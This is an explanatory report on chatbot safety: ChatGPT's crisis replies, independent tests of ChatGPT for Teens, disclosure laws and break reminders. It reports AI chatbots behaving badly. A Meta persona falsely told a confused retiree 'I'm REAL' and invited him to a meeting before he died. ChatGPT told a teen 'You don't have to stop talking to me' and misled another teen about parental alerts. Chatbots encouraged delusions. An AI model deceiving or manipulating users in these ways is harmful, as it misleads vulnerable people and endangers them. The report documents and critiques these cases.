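The automated tests probably exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that a language model graded the replies and that the company built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly. The August model was therefore bound to score poorly, and a different model could have done better without being safer overall. On two older self-harm tests, scores rose much less, from 87% to 93% and from 81% to 89%.

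OpenAI didn't publish the rate of poor replies before or after the update, so the 65% reduction could be from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%. These measures all assess what ChatGPT wrote, not whether users in crisis found help or felt better.

In May 2026, OpenAI reported further gains for long conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that the model can use in later conversations. The notes address the problem that a question can look innocent without its history. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. Safe replies rose by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the signs were spread over several conversations.

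These figures come from internal tests of difficult simulated cases, and OpenAI again didn't give the starting rates. In October, it had claimed more than 95% reliability in long conversations. A score of 95% can't rise by half, so the two tests must differ in difficulty or scoring, and readers can't compare their results to track progress from one year to the next.

### Independent tests of crisis replies

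Outside tests are less favourable, but they covered different products and mostly different situations. In 2025, Jared Moore and colleagues tested chatbots as therapists and found that they expressed stigma towards people with mental illness and sometimes encouraged delusions, contrary to good medical practice. The study predates the October update, so it can't show whether OpenAI's retraining worked. Other researchers found that chatbots failed to refer users to available services for self-harm, sexual assault or substance abuse.

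Companion chatbots seem to do worse than assistants. They did much worse in the comparison of replies to adolescents cited at the start of this reference, but the gap may be different for adults because some companies apply stricter rules to teenagers.

In a fair test of OpenAI's claims, outside clinicians would grade replies from the August and October versions of the model to the same new conversations, without knowing which version wrote which reply. Some of those conversations would have to run to hundreds of messages, because ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges, such as a single message about suicide and one reply.

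## ChatGPT for Teens tested before and after launch

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute was already testing ChatGPT's protections on accounts registered to teenagers when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. It then sent the same prompts again and published the comparison on 7 October in its report *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). After the launch, replies to teenagers in crisis named a hotline less often but more often suggested talking to a trusted adult. Alerts to parents rarely arrived, though OpenAI disputes that part of the test.

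### How the protections are meant to work

ChatGPT for Teens is a set of rules, filters and settings that OpenAI turns on for 13- to 17-year-olds, rather than a separate app or model. Character.AI had ended open-ended chat for minors nine months earlier, but OpenAI kept it and promised stronger safeguards.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), people enter the teen version automatically if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if the company's software estimates that they are under 18. The signals used for that estimate include how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is used, and the user's stated age, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026).

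The model follows stricter rules in the teen version. It must not use romantic language, make users emotionally dependent on it, or suggest that it is conscious or has feelings. It should also refuse sexual or violent roleplay, even if it is not graphic.

Parents can use parental controls only if they link their account to their child's. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that a linked parent can change settings and block use during certain hours but can't read the teenager's conversations. Either of them can unlink the accounts, and OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does.

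Linked parents can also receive alerts. When OpenAI's systems flag a serious concern about self-harm or disordered eating, trained reviewers check it before the company contacts the parent, which it aims to do within an hour. The review should reduce false alarms. OpenAI announced the eating-disorder alerts at the launch, but they didn't start until 10 September.

A failure at any step weakens the later ones. If OpenAI recognized 80% of teenagers, half of those had a linked parent, and the alerts caught 70% of crises, parents would hear about 28% of crises. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky asked at launch for the real figures, including how many families had linked accounts. By October, according to Common Sense Media, OpenAI had published no safety data on individual features.

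### Missed teenagers and restricted adults

A company that uses age prediction has to decide how much evidence to require before restricting an account. Suppose 50,000 of a million accounts registered to adults really belong to teenagers. A system that requires little evidence might catch 90% of the teenagers but wrongly restrict 10% of the adults. It would miss 5,000 teenagers and restrict 95,000 adults. A system that requires more evidence might catch 60% of the teenagers and restrict 1% of the adults. It would restrict only 9,500 adults but leave 20,000 teenagers in the adult version.

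OpenAI said in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that it puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when these conflict. It later said that it defaults to the safer version when it is unsure of someone's age. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were placed in teen mode and saw having to prove their age as an invasion of privacy. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that they can do so through Persona, a service Character.AI also used, which deletes their selfie or identity document within seven days. OpenAI's descriptions of the system don't state how often it mistakes adults for teenagers or teenagers for adults.

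The company is also likely to hear much more about adults mistaken for teenagers than about the reverse, because adults notice the restrictions and complain, while teenagers who registered as adults to avoid them have no reason to report the mistake.

The institute tested the system with several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts during and after school hours. They wrote about starting puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, but none of the accounts switched to the teen version.

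In *ChatGPT poses "unacceptable risk" to teens, third-party testing shows* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI responds that it deliberately requires several signals and can take up to two weeks to make a prediction. In the meantime it applies some extra protections, which are weaker than those in the teen version. The institute's testers saw no change in the safeguards.

The test ended halfway through those two weeks, so the accounts might have switched later. But it shows that an account can stay in the adult version for a week despite many signs that the user is a teenager, and that stating an age of 13 doesn't switch it immediately. OpenAI could reasonably give such a statement more weight, because adults gain little by claiming to be 13, while teenagers have an obvious motive to claim to be older. An adult writing fiction might trigger the switch by accident, but could reverse it with a selfie.

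### What changed in the replies

The first round of testing ran from 13 July to 17 August and the second from 25 August to 28 September, each with about half of the more than 4,000 prompts. The main comparison used 390 prompts about mental health, which testers sent from linked accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of these prompts warranted a crisis resource, and the table covers the replies to them.

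| What the reply contained | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A referral to a specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The institute's summary says that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals after the launch. It had missed 23% before the launch, so most of this failure predates the teen version. The three-point increase amounts to about six replies and could easily be due to chance. The number of replies that included hotlines and the number that referred users to professionals each fell by about 20, so chance is a less likely explanation for those drops.

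The changes also varied widely by topic. Hotline mentions fell from 63% to 3% for depression and from 64% to 32% for psychosis, but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. For suicide and self-harm they fell from 88% to 77%, though the share of replies with any resource stayed at 88%. The suicide and self-harm result is the most serious, because Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* sets a minimum of 95% for detecting clear disclosures of a crisis. ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD that didn't need one.

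The content of the replies was often better than these figures suggest. The institute's clinical reviewers judged much of the advice sound and some of it better than before the launch. ChatGPT generally didn't provide methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food. It refused sexual roleplay both before and after the launch, so the launch doesn't explain those refusals. It was less consistent with violent scenes, sometimes declining to take part and then continuing the story.

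The promise that ChatGPT would stop acting like a friend seems to have had little effect. The institute sent 168 prompts on friendship and similar subjects from accounts registered to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, and most replies were much the same as before the launch. Both before and after the launch, when a tester wrote that their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

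After the launch, replies to the same prompts were about half as long but harder to read, with the reading level rising from roughly eighth grade to tenth. Before the launch, almost every reply to the 201 crisis prompts contained a question, often to check whether the teenager was safe at that moment. Afterwards, only 13% did. Shorter replies have less room for a question, a hotline or a referral, so the change in length may explain several of the declines.

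### Alerts to parents

To find out what triggers an alert, the institute created more than a dozen accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent's account. Testers posed as four teenagers, two with suicidal thoughts or self-harm and two with eating disorders, and disclosed the problem within the first few messages. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and none produced an alert.

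Four alerts did arrive during the longer rounds of testing. Before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts from one account, 541 of which warranted a crisis resource. The parent's account received two alerts, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from another account, 251 of which warranted a crisis resource. The parent received two alerts, each within an hour of testing on that subject. The institute concluded that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a disclosure is.

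OpenAI objects that alerts can't start until about three hours after two accounts are linked. In a statement quoted in Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026), it says most of the testing may have finished before then. Tom Siegel, who leads the institute, replied in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that several accounts had been linked for longer than that and still produced no alerts.

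The delay weakens the institute's conclusion about conversation history. An account with weeks of conversations has usually also been linked for weeks, so the waiting period could produce the same pattern. Only the new accounts that had been linked for more than three hours can help distinguish the two explanations, and the institute gives their number only as "some" or "several". If alerts worked half the time, three such accounts would all produce no alerts about one time in eight, but six would do so only one time in 64. Any conversation about eating disorders before 10 September also couldn't have triggered an alert. One of the later alerts followed a test on 28 August, three days after the second round began, so weeks of history may not be necessary.

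The three-day delay is harder to excuse, because that account had been in use much longer than three hours. The alerts after the launch came faster, but two emails are too few to show an improvement. Neither email included the time of the conversation, which makes it harder for a parent to judge how urgent the danger is.

More alerts would not always be better. One of the invented teenagers lived with an abusive father, and alerting a father like that might put a real child in danger. Teenagers also need to know what an alert could reveal. ChatGPT told one supposed 16-year-old that it would not contact their parents, even though the account was linked and alerts were switched on.

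### How far the comparison can be trusted

The institute sent the same prompts to similar accounts in both rounds, so the comparison is more informative than a single test. But the institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the new teen settings may not have caused the differences. Sending the prompts to adult accounts in both rounds would have helped to separate these explanations, because a similar drop in adult accounts would suggest that the model had changed.

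Testers also left ChatGPT's memory on, so earlier crisis prompts may have affected later replies. They scored the replies for hotlines and referrals, but the institute didn't calculate how often scorers agreed. Real teenagers may be less explicit than testers, which would make a crisis harder to detect. However, few would send hundreds of prompts about a dozen conditions.

The study also didn't measure harm to real users. A reply without a hotline number may still lead a teenager to tell their mother, which might help more than a number they never call. OpenAI told Fried that its own larger-scale data showed under-18s seeing more hotline information over the same period. But that amount could have risen just because OpenAI identified more users as teenagers, so the share of crisis conversations in which a hotline appeared would be more informative.

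The institute also campaigns, and has demanded that OpenAI restrict ChatGPT to adults until its protections demonstrably work, as Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) had already called for minors to stay off companion apps. The organisation also receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The institute says it has full editorial independence.

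The institute's overall rating of "unacceptable risk" is a judgment about how severe and how likely the harms are, so it depends more on the institute's standards than the percentages do. The institute and OpenAI also disagree about what some controls are for. Parents can set Study Hours, during which new chats open in a tutoring mode, but a teenager can leave that mode by deleting a tag from the message. The institute counts this as a failure, while OpenAI told Fried that it was deliberate. Parents who expect the mode to be locked may still be misled, and the states suing OpenAI allege something similar about its safety claims in general.

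### What a stronger evaluation would need

To test age prediction, evaluators would need accounts whose owners' ages they had confirmed, perhaps from volunteer families. They could then report the share of teenagers the system missed and the share of adults it restricted, and follow the accounts for longer than two weeks.

To test the replies, evaluators could send the same prompts to teen and adult accounts at the same time, using the same model. Clinicians would then grade the replies without knowing which type of account each came from. To test the alerts, evaluators could wait a day after linking the accounts, then vary the length of the chat history and the seriousness of the disclosure separately. This would test the institute's explanation directly.

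Only OpenAI could study how the new features affect large numbers of real teenagers. It released them gradually, so it could have chosen at random which accounts received them first and compared the groups. With families' consent, researchers could also ask whether an alert was correct, how quickly the parent responded and whether the teenager got help.

The only relevant change since the test is that OpenAI's help page now warns that alerts may take up to a few hours to start after accounts are linked. The delay matters most to parents who link accounts because they are already worried, since they may assume the alerts work at once. In its statement to Marketplace on 5 November, OpenAI still disputed the findings and mentioned no fix. Neither side appears to have published a retest.

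## Telling users that the chatbot is not human

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef from New Jersey, died in March 2025 after a fall on his way to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot persona he knew from Facebook Messenger. The chat carried a notice that the messages came from AI, but he still believed that a woman was waiting for him in New York.

California, New York and the European Union now require companies to tell users when they are talking to a machine. Supporters hope that disclosure will prevent deception, correct misplaced trust and reduce emotional attachment. The evidence is good for the first aim, mixed for the second and weakest for the third.

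### What Wongbandue saw on his screen

Wongbandue had suffered a stroke in 2017 and had recently become confused at times. His family gave Reuters the transcript of his chats, and *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) describes what was on the screen. Text at the top read: "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate." The first few messages from the chatbot persona, Billie, pushed this warning out of view. The letters "AI" stayed in small type under the persona's name, but a blue check mark, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic, appeared beside its picture. The chat was in the same inbox as his conversations with friends and family.

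The chatbot told Wongbandue it had feelings for him and suggested meeting. He asked repeatedly whether it was real. It replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" and later gave him an address and a door code. His wife and children tried to stop him from going. He left on the evening of 25 March, fell near a car park and died three days later.

His daughter Julie thinks he probably would not have believed in the woman if the chatbot had not claimed to be real. Nobody can be sure, because he was confused and determined to go. But the transcript shows that he had doubts, asked whether she was real, and was falsely told that she was.

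The notice's wording was also a problem. "Generated by AI" describes how a company produces the messages, so only a reader who knows what AI is can conclude from it that Billie is not a real woman. Julie's mother answered "It's a what?" when Julie told her that Billie was an AI.

Meta declined to comment on the death. Its more than 200 pages of internal chatbot rules did not prohibit chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users. Four months after the death, Billie and other Meta personas were still doing both in chats with a Reuters reporter.

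### What the laws require

| | California's SB 243 | New York's companion law | Article 50 of the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| Chatbots covered | Those that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Those that remember users, ask unprompted emotional questions and keep up a personal dialogue | All AI systems meant to interact directly with people |
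| When adults must be told | When a reasonable person would be misled | At the start, at most once a day, and at least every three hours | By the first interaction, unless it is obvious |
| Enforcement | Lawsuits by people who suffer an injury | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | Mainly national authorities, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) does not require companies to remind adults that a chatbot is not human. If an app makes it clear that its companions are artificial, an adult may never receive a notice. Companies must always tell users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human, and must repeat this at least every three hours of continuing conversation, along with a reminder to take a break. The law has taken effect, according to JD Supra's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*.

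SB 243 also requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a crisis protocol, which must include referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts. Companies must publish details of the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals they made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation.

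California is still revising its rules for minors. *CA SB1119* (California Legislature, 2026), which passed the Assembly on 31 August, would amend the section of SB 243 on disclosure duties. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the governor signed a set of bills in September to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions.

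New York's law covers adults and minors, whether or not they already know that they are talking to a chatbot. The State of New York's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) requires a spoken or written statement that the user "is not communicating with a human". It also requires a crisis protocol, but only the attorney general can enforce the law. The duty to notify users took effect in November 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025).

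New York's law applies less clearly to general-purpose assistants. It exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help, and OpenAI might argue that this describes ChatGPT. California's matching exemption covers only chatbots used solely for such purposes, so its law more clearly applies to an assistant that also discusses a user's divorce. Both states exempt bots that only provide customer service.

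The EU rule also covers service bots. According to the European Commission's *Article 50*, it applies to providers, meaning companies that develop an AI system, or have one developed, and offer it under their own name. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that providers of older systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply with a separate duty to mark AI-generated content, but had no grace period for telling users that a chatbot is not human.

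The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are not binding, but they are much more detailed than either state law. Under the guidelines, one prominent notice is usually enough, but a notice hidden in the terms and conditions is not, and neither is calling the chatbot an "assistant". They also say that periodic reminders are likely to be necessary for AI companions and for vulnerable users, though people stop noticing banners they see too often. A chatbot should also disclose what it is whenever a user asks or seems confused about it.

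None of these rules was in force when Wongbandue died. New York's reminders might not have helped him, because his whole exchange with Billie was only about a thousand words long and may never have lasted three hours without a break. A duty to answer truthfully would have applied each time he asked whether Billie was real.

New York has since passed a law that bans certain replies instead of requiring a notice. The governor signed it on 28 October 2026 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bars companies from giving minors a chatbot that suggests it is human, alive or able to feel human emotions. It covers general-purpose assistants as well as companions, and companies must check users' ages before they offer those features to adults. The law would therefore prohibit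 a reply like "I'm REAL" to a 15-year-old, but it would not have protected a 76-year-old man.

### Preventing deception

A notice can prevent deception only if the user might otherwise believe that the chatbot is a person. Someone who downloads Replika or opens ChatGPT usually knows that it is a chatbot. The risk of deception is greater where people expect to be talking to a person, as in a Messenger inbox, a phone call or a support email signed "Sam", like the one Cursor's customers received.

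Experiments show that people generally believe a clear label. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. They told some readers that an AI had written the argument and others that a human expert had. More than nine in ten believed what they were told.

That result is good evidence that disclosure can prevent deception, but the conditions were favourable. The readers saw a label they could hardly miss, and nothing in the text contradicted it. The result also means that people will generally believe a false label, so a chatbot that claims to be human can do as much harm as an honest notice can prevent.

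The laws differ in how much they protect people who are easily misled. The test in SB 243 is what a "reasonable person" would believe, and Meta could argue that such a person would notice the letters "AI" under Billie's name. But a court might find that a reasonable person would also believe repeated assurances. This defence is weaker under the EU guidelines, because a company has to consider everyone likely to use the chatbot. Where that includes elderly or disabled people, the company must expect its average user to be less observant.

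### Why a company may prefer to say nothing

Telling customers that they are talking to a chatbot can greatly reduce sales. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) describes a field experiment in which a financial company randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from a skilled worker, an inexperienced worker or a voice chatbot. When the chatbot did not reveal what it was, it sold as much as the skilled workers and about four times as much as the inexperienced ones. Disclosing at the start of the call that it was a chatbot reduced purchases by almost 80%.

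If the chatbot that did not disclose it was a machine had sold to 200 of every 1,000 customers, for example, the one that did would have sold to about 40. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine gave shorter answers and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although the calls followed the same structure. Sales fell less when the chatbot disclosed later in the call. They also fell less among customers with previous experience of AI, which suggests the effect may be smaller now that chatbots are common.

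The experiment measured sales, not whether customers benefited, so it can't show that they were better off not being told they were talking to a chatbot. Some of those who hung up may have missed a useful product, while others may have avoided one they didn't need.

Mozafari, Weiger and Hammerschmidt described the dilemma that disclosure poses for companies in *The Chatbot Disclosure Dilemma* (2020) and studied it further in *Trust me, I'm a bot* (2022). Their participants read about imaginary encounters with customer service. When the service mattered a lot to the customer, disclosing that the agent was a chatbot lowered trust and made people less inclined to stay with the company. When the chatbot failed to solve the problem, disclosure made people more inclined to stay, perhaps because they expect less of a machine. A company that knows its chatbot often fails may therefore gain from telling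 customers that it is not human.

Later work gives other reasons why the loss is not inevitable. Castelo, Boegershausen and colleagues found that people rated identical service lower when it came from a bot, because they assumed that the company was saving money at their expense (*Understanding and Improving Consumer Reactions to Service Bots*, 2023). The difference disappeared when the company passed on some of the savings as lower prices. Jin, Walker and Reczek found that shoppers buying embarrassing products responded better to a clearly identified chatbot than to a human agent (*Avoiding embarrassment online*, 2024).

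Even so, many companies will expect disclosure to reduce their sales, and a company that discloses voluntarily may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. A legal duty removes that disadvantage by applying to both. A company can also protect its sales by disclosing late. Article 50 prohibits this by requiring the notice no later than the first interaction. California's AB 1609 will also bar large businesses from passing off service bots as human.

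Companion apps have a similar incentive, since a persona that seems human may hold people's attention longer. Current and former Meta employees told Reuters that the company's chatbot rules reflected its emphasis on engagement. Two of them said that Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this.

### Correcting trust

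The EU guidelines say that disclosure should help people avoid overreliance and adjust their trust. To do this, disclosure has to make people more likely to reject the chatbot's wrong answers while still accepting most of the right ones, not just make them trust it less.

A label can lower users' trust in a chatbot without improving their judgment. Suppose that 90 of a chatbot's 100 answers are right and that users accept all of them. A label then makes users reject three in every ten answers, but doesn't help them tell which are wrong. They avoid three wrong answers but lose 27 right ones, and still accept seven wrong ones.

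Experiments suggest that a bare label does even less than this. In the sycophancy experiment described earlier, Cheng and colleagues' labels lowered trust without making people less likely to follow the advice. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, the political arguments shifted readers' views by about the same amount whatever the label.

Customers in the study by Luo and colleagues did change their behaviour when told they were talking to a chatbot. Poor performance doesn't explain this, since the chatbot sold as well as skilled staff when customers weren't told. The difference may come from the decision people faced. They lose nothing by reading an argument, whereas a customer on the phone can end an unwanted sales call as soon as they learn the caller is a machine.

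None of these experiments tested whether a label helps people spot factual errors, such as an invented refund rule. There is little reason to expect it would, because "you are talking to AI" does not show which answer is wrong. Moffatt, the passenger misled by Air Canada, knew the airline's website had a support chatbot and relied on it anyway. A warning about accuracy is more relevant, but general disclaimers have the weaknesses described in the section on service bots. A link to the rule itself would let users check the chatbot's answer.

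### Reducing attachment

In some experiments, people feel less close to a chatbot when they know it isn't human. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness* (Kleinert et al., 2026), 492 people exchanged written answers to questions with a partner. When the conversation was personal and participants thought their partner was human, they felt closer to the AI than to real people. The AI seems to have gained this advantage by revealing more about itself, although the life it described was made up. Participants who knew their partner was an AI felt less close to it and put less effort into their own answers.

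*AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) reached a similar result with single messages. People felt more heard by replies from an AI than by replies from other people, but the feeling weakened when they learned that the reply came from an AI.

These results support telling people once, at the start. They provide much less evidence about reminders, because both experiments compared people who had different beliefs about their partner. A Replika user who gets New York's notice after three hours already knows that the chatbot is not human, so the notice doesn't change that belief. Participants in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues also knew that they were talking to an AI, and many of them became attached to it.

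### The argument that reminders backfire

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminding users that a chatbot is not human may fail or do harm. They base their argument on related studies, not a trial of reminders, in an opinion paper published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* on 18 February 2026. UW-Milwaukee summarizes the paper in *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. Laestadius also co-wrote the study of emotional dependence on Replika cited earlier.

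They first argue that people in relationships with chatbots already know their companion isn't human and become attached anyway, so reminding them tells them nothing new. This is the best-supported part of the argument, and it fits what Kirk and colleagues found.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also think that reminders could strengthen attachment. Many people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so can't judge them or spread gossip at school. A reminder might therefore reassure them that it is safe to say more, and confiding makes people feel closer to the chatbot.

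The evidence is divided on whether people confide more in a computer than in a person. In *It's only a computer* (Lucas, Gratch and colleagues, 2014), 239 people had a health interview with a virtual character. Those who thought a computer controlled it were less afraid of revealing personal matters than those who thought a person did, and observers judged them more willing to open up. But in *The media inequality* (2017), Mou and Xu compared people's chats with humans and with Xiaoice, a Chinese chatbot, and found that people revealed more of themselves to humans. Kleinert and colleagues' participants also put more into their answers when they believed their partner was human.

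The setting may explain the conflict. People in a health interview have embarrassing facts to hide, and talking to a machine removes the fear of being judged. Strangers getting to know each other open up partly because the other person does, and personal details from a machine may seem to count for less. Companion users have both kinds of conversation, so a reminder might make the same person say more about a shameful habit and less about their childhood.

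If users already know that the chatbot isn't human, a reminder could make them confide more only by bringing that fact to mind. But this might also weaken attachment, as lawmakers intend, by interrupting a conversation that had begun to feel like one with a person. We can't tell from reasoning alone which effect is larger.

The third concern is that reminders could distress users. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo cite research on a "bittersweet paradox", in which users take comfort from a chatbot but are sad that it isn't human. A reminder might worsen the loneliness of someone who feels that nobody else supports them. They fear that, at worst, it could encourage suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join the chatbot in its own world. They point to such a wish in the last message of a young person who died by suicide. That message is a reason to take the danger seriously, but it does not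 show that a reminder played any part.

Campos-Castillo repeats the argument in an interview with Michigan State University (Higley, 2026, *Ask the expert*) and says there is no clear evidence that reminders prevent attachment. She also says New York's notice states that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", but the enacted law only requires the notice to say that the user isn't communicating with a human. The difference matters for her argument because a lonely person would probably find it more hurtful to read that the companion can't care about them than that it isn't human.

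She and Laestadius do not want to abolish reminders, but they want researchers to find out how to word them and when to send or withhold them. They expect reminders to do less harm when the conversation is not emotionally intense. New York's rule is based on elapsed time, so a reminder can arrive while someone is describing a bereavement. However, the law sets only a maximum interval, so a company could send the reminder early, such as after two hours during a chat about football, and start counting again.

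### A trial that would settle the question

A useful trial would recruit adults who already use a companion chatbot heavily and feel attached to it. Researchers would tell everyone at the start that the chatbot is an AI, then randomly assign them to one of four groups for several months:

- no further notices
- New York's notice at fixed intervals
- the same notice, but only during calm parts of a conversation
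- a neutral notice at fixed intervals, for example about the app's settings

The neutral notice is a control, because any pop-up interrupts the conversation and might shorten use regardless of its wording. If New York's notice and the neutral one had the same effect, the statement that the chatbot is not human would have added nothing. A later section covers reminders to take a break.

The intervals would have to be shorter than three hours for many participants, because typical users, like the adults in Zhang and colleagues' survey, seldom chat for that long.

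Researchers would need to measure distress soon after each notice, and to track how much people confide in the chatbot, their emotional dependence, their loneliness and their time with other people over the whole study. A reminder could upset people for ten minutes but help them over three months, or the reverse. Conversation logs could show whether people confided more after a notice, which would directly test the most disputed step in Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's argument.

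The trial would also have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, each group needs roughly 16/d² people. Detecting a modest effect of 0.2 would require 400 people per group, and an effect of 0.1 would require 1,600, or 6,400 in all. Even that would be too few to rule out rare, severe harm, so the researchers would need to watch participants closely and stop sending notices to anyone the notices seemed to harm.

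New York's law would not allow a trial group without reminders, but California's SB 243 does not require reminders for adults who know they are talking to a machine, so a company could run the trial with adults there.

A cheaper but weaker test would use New York's starting date. If a company began sending reminders only to New Yorkers in November 2025, researchers could compare how use and signs of distress changed there and in New Jersey over the same months. If the company introduced reminders everywhere at once, researchers could only compare its figures from before and after, and other changes to the chatbot could easily distort that comparison.

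## Break reminders, time limits and periods without AI

Someone who knows that a chatbot isn't human may still talk to it for longer than they want to. Companies and regulators have tried to shorten use with measures that range from mild to drastic: reminders that users can dismiss, limits they can lift, limits they can't, and the removal of access. No chatbot company appears to have published evidence that its reminders or limits reduce use or help anyone. The best evidence comes from a randomized trial published in November 2026, in which people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely.

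### Reminders that users can dismiss

ChatGPT has shown break reminders during long sessions since 4 August 2025. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) shows the pop-up, which reads, "is this a good time for a break?" The two buttons are labelled "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", so neither mentions stopping. The announcement doesn't give the session length that triggers a reminder or any data on how people respond. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* expresses scepticism for that reason. OpenAI did say it would keep tuning when and how the reminders appear, which would be hard without measuring whether people stop.

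OpenAI's safety researchers suggested nudging people in very long sessions to take a break, after the company's trial with the MIT Media Lab found that the heaviest users fared worst. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, report that some colleagues thought the trial too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI adopted the suggestion only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. The colleagues' criticism was reasonable, since the link between heavy use and worse outcomes was only a correlation. But a reminder takes little work to add and is easy to withdraw, so the company didn't need strong evidence to try one.

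OpenAI says it judges ChatGPT by whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, rather than by how long they spend using it. A break reminder does little to lower that measure, because someone who stops at midnight and returns at breakfast still counts as a daily user, even if their use is compulsive.

ChatGPT suggests that teenagers take a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours, according to a CNN report carried in NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). Other products and laws use different thresholds.

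| Reminder | Who gets it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI's notice | Users of its characters | After 60 minutes of continuous use |
| ChatGPT for Teens | Users identified as under 18 | After 90 minutes of use within three hours |
| China's rules | All users of human-like companion services | After every two hours of continuous use |
| California's SB 243 | Known minors using companion chatbots | At least every three hours |

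OpenAI adds up time across conversations, so a teenager who closes the app for ten minutes between them should still get a reminder. A company that counts only continuous use might restart its count after each break. None of these reminders would reach someone who opens an app for five minutes, 20 times a day, even though that habit may be more compulsive than one long evening session.

### China's two-hour rule

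China's rules on human-like chatbots took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a person's character and way of speaking to offer continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are exempt unless they also offer such interaction. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) is a Japanese translation of the full text.

Article 18 requires two reminders. When a company finds that a user shows signs of excessive dependence, it must remind them prominently, for example with a pop-up, that AI is generating the conversation. It must also remind users to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use. In the full text, the two-hour reminder applies to everyone, although an English summary, Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), presents it as a measure for dependent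 users only.

The rules also ban companies from prolonging a conversation when a user asks to leave. This ban protects adults, unlike the laws in Washington and Oregon against pressuring users to stay.

A company that refuses to correct a violation can be fined up to 100,000 yuan, or about $15,000, and up to 200,000 yuan if the violation harmed someone's life or health. These are small sums for a large company, but the authorities can also order it to stop offering the service. A company whose service has at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users must assess the service's safety and report to the provincial regulator. The assessment has to cover how long people use the service, so regulators should eventually have figures on use, though the rules don't require anyone to publish them.

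### Limits that users can lift

Anthropic lets Claude users set their own break reminders and quiet hours. If they open Claude during quiet hours, they see a reminder that they had set the time aside, and can click "Continue". The design respects their choice, but it relies on self-control when they have least of it. It also reaches only people who have already decided to cut down.

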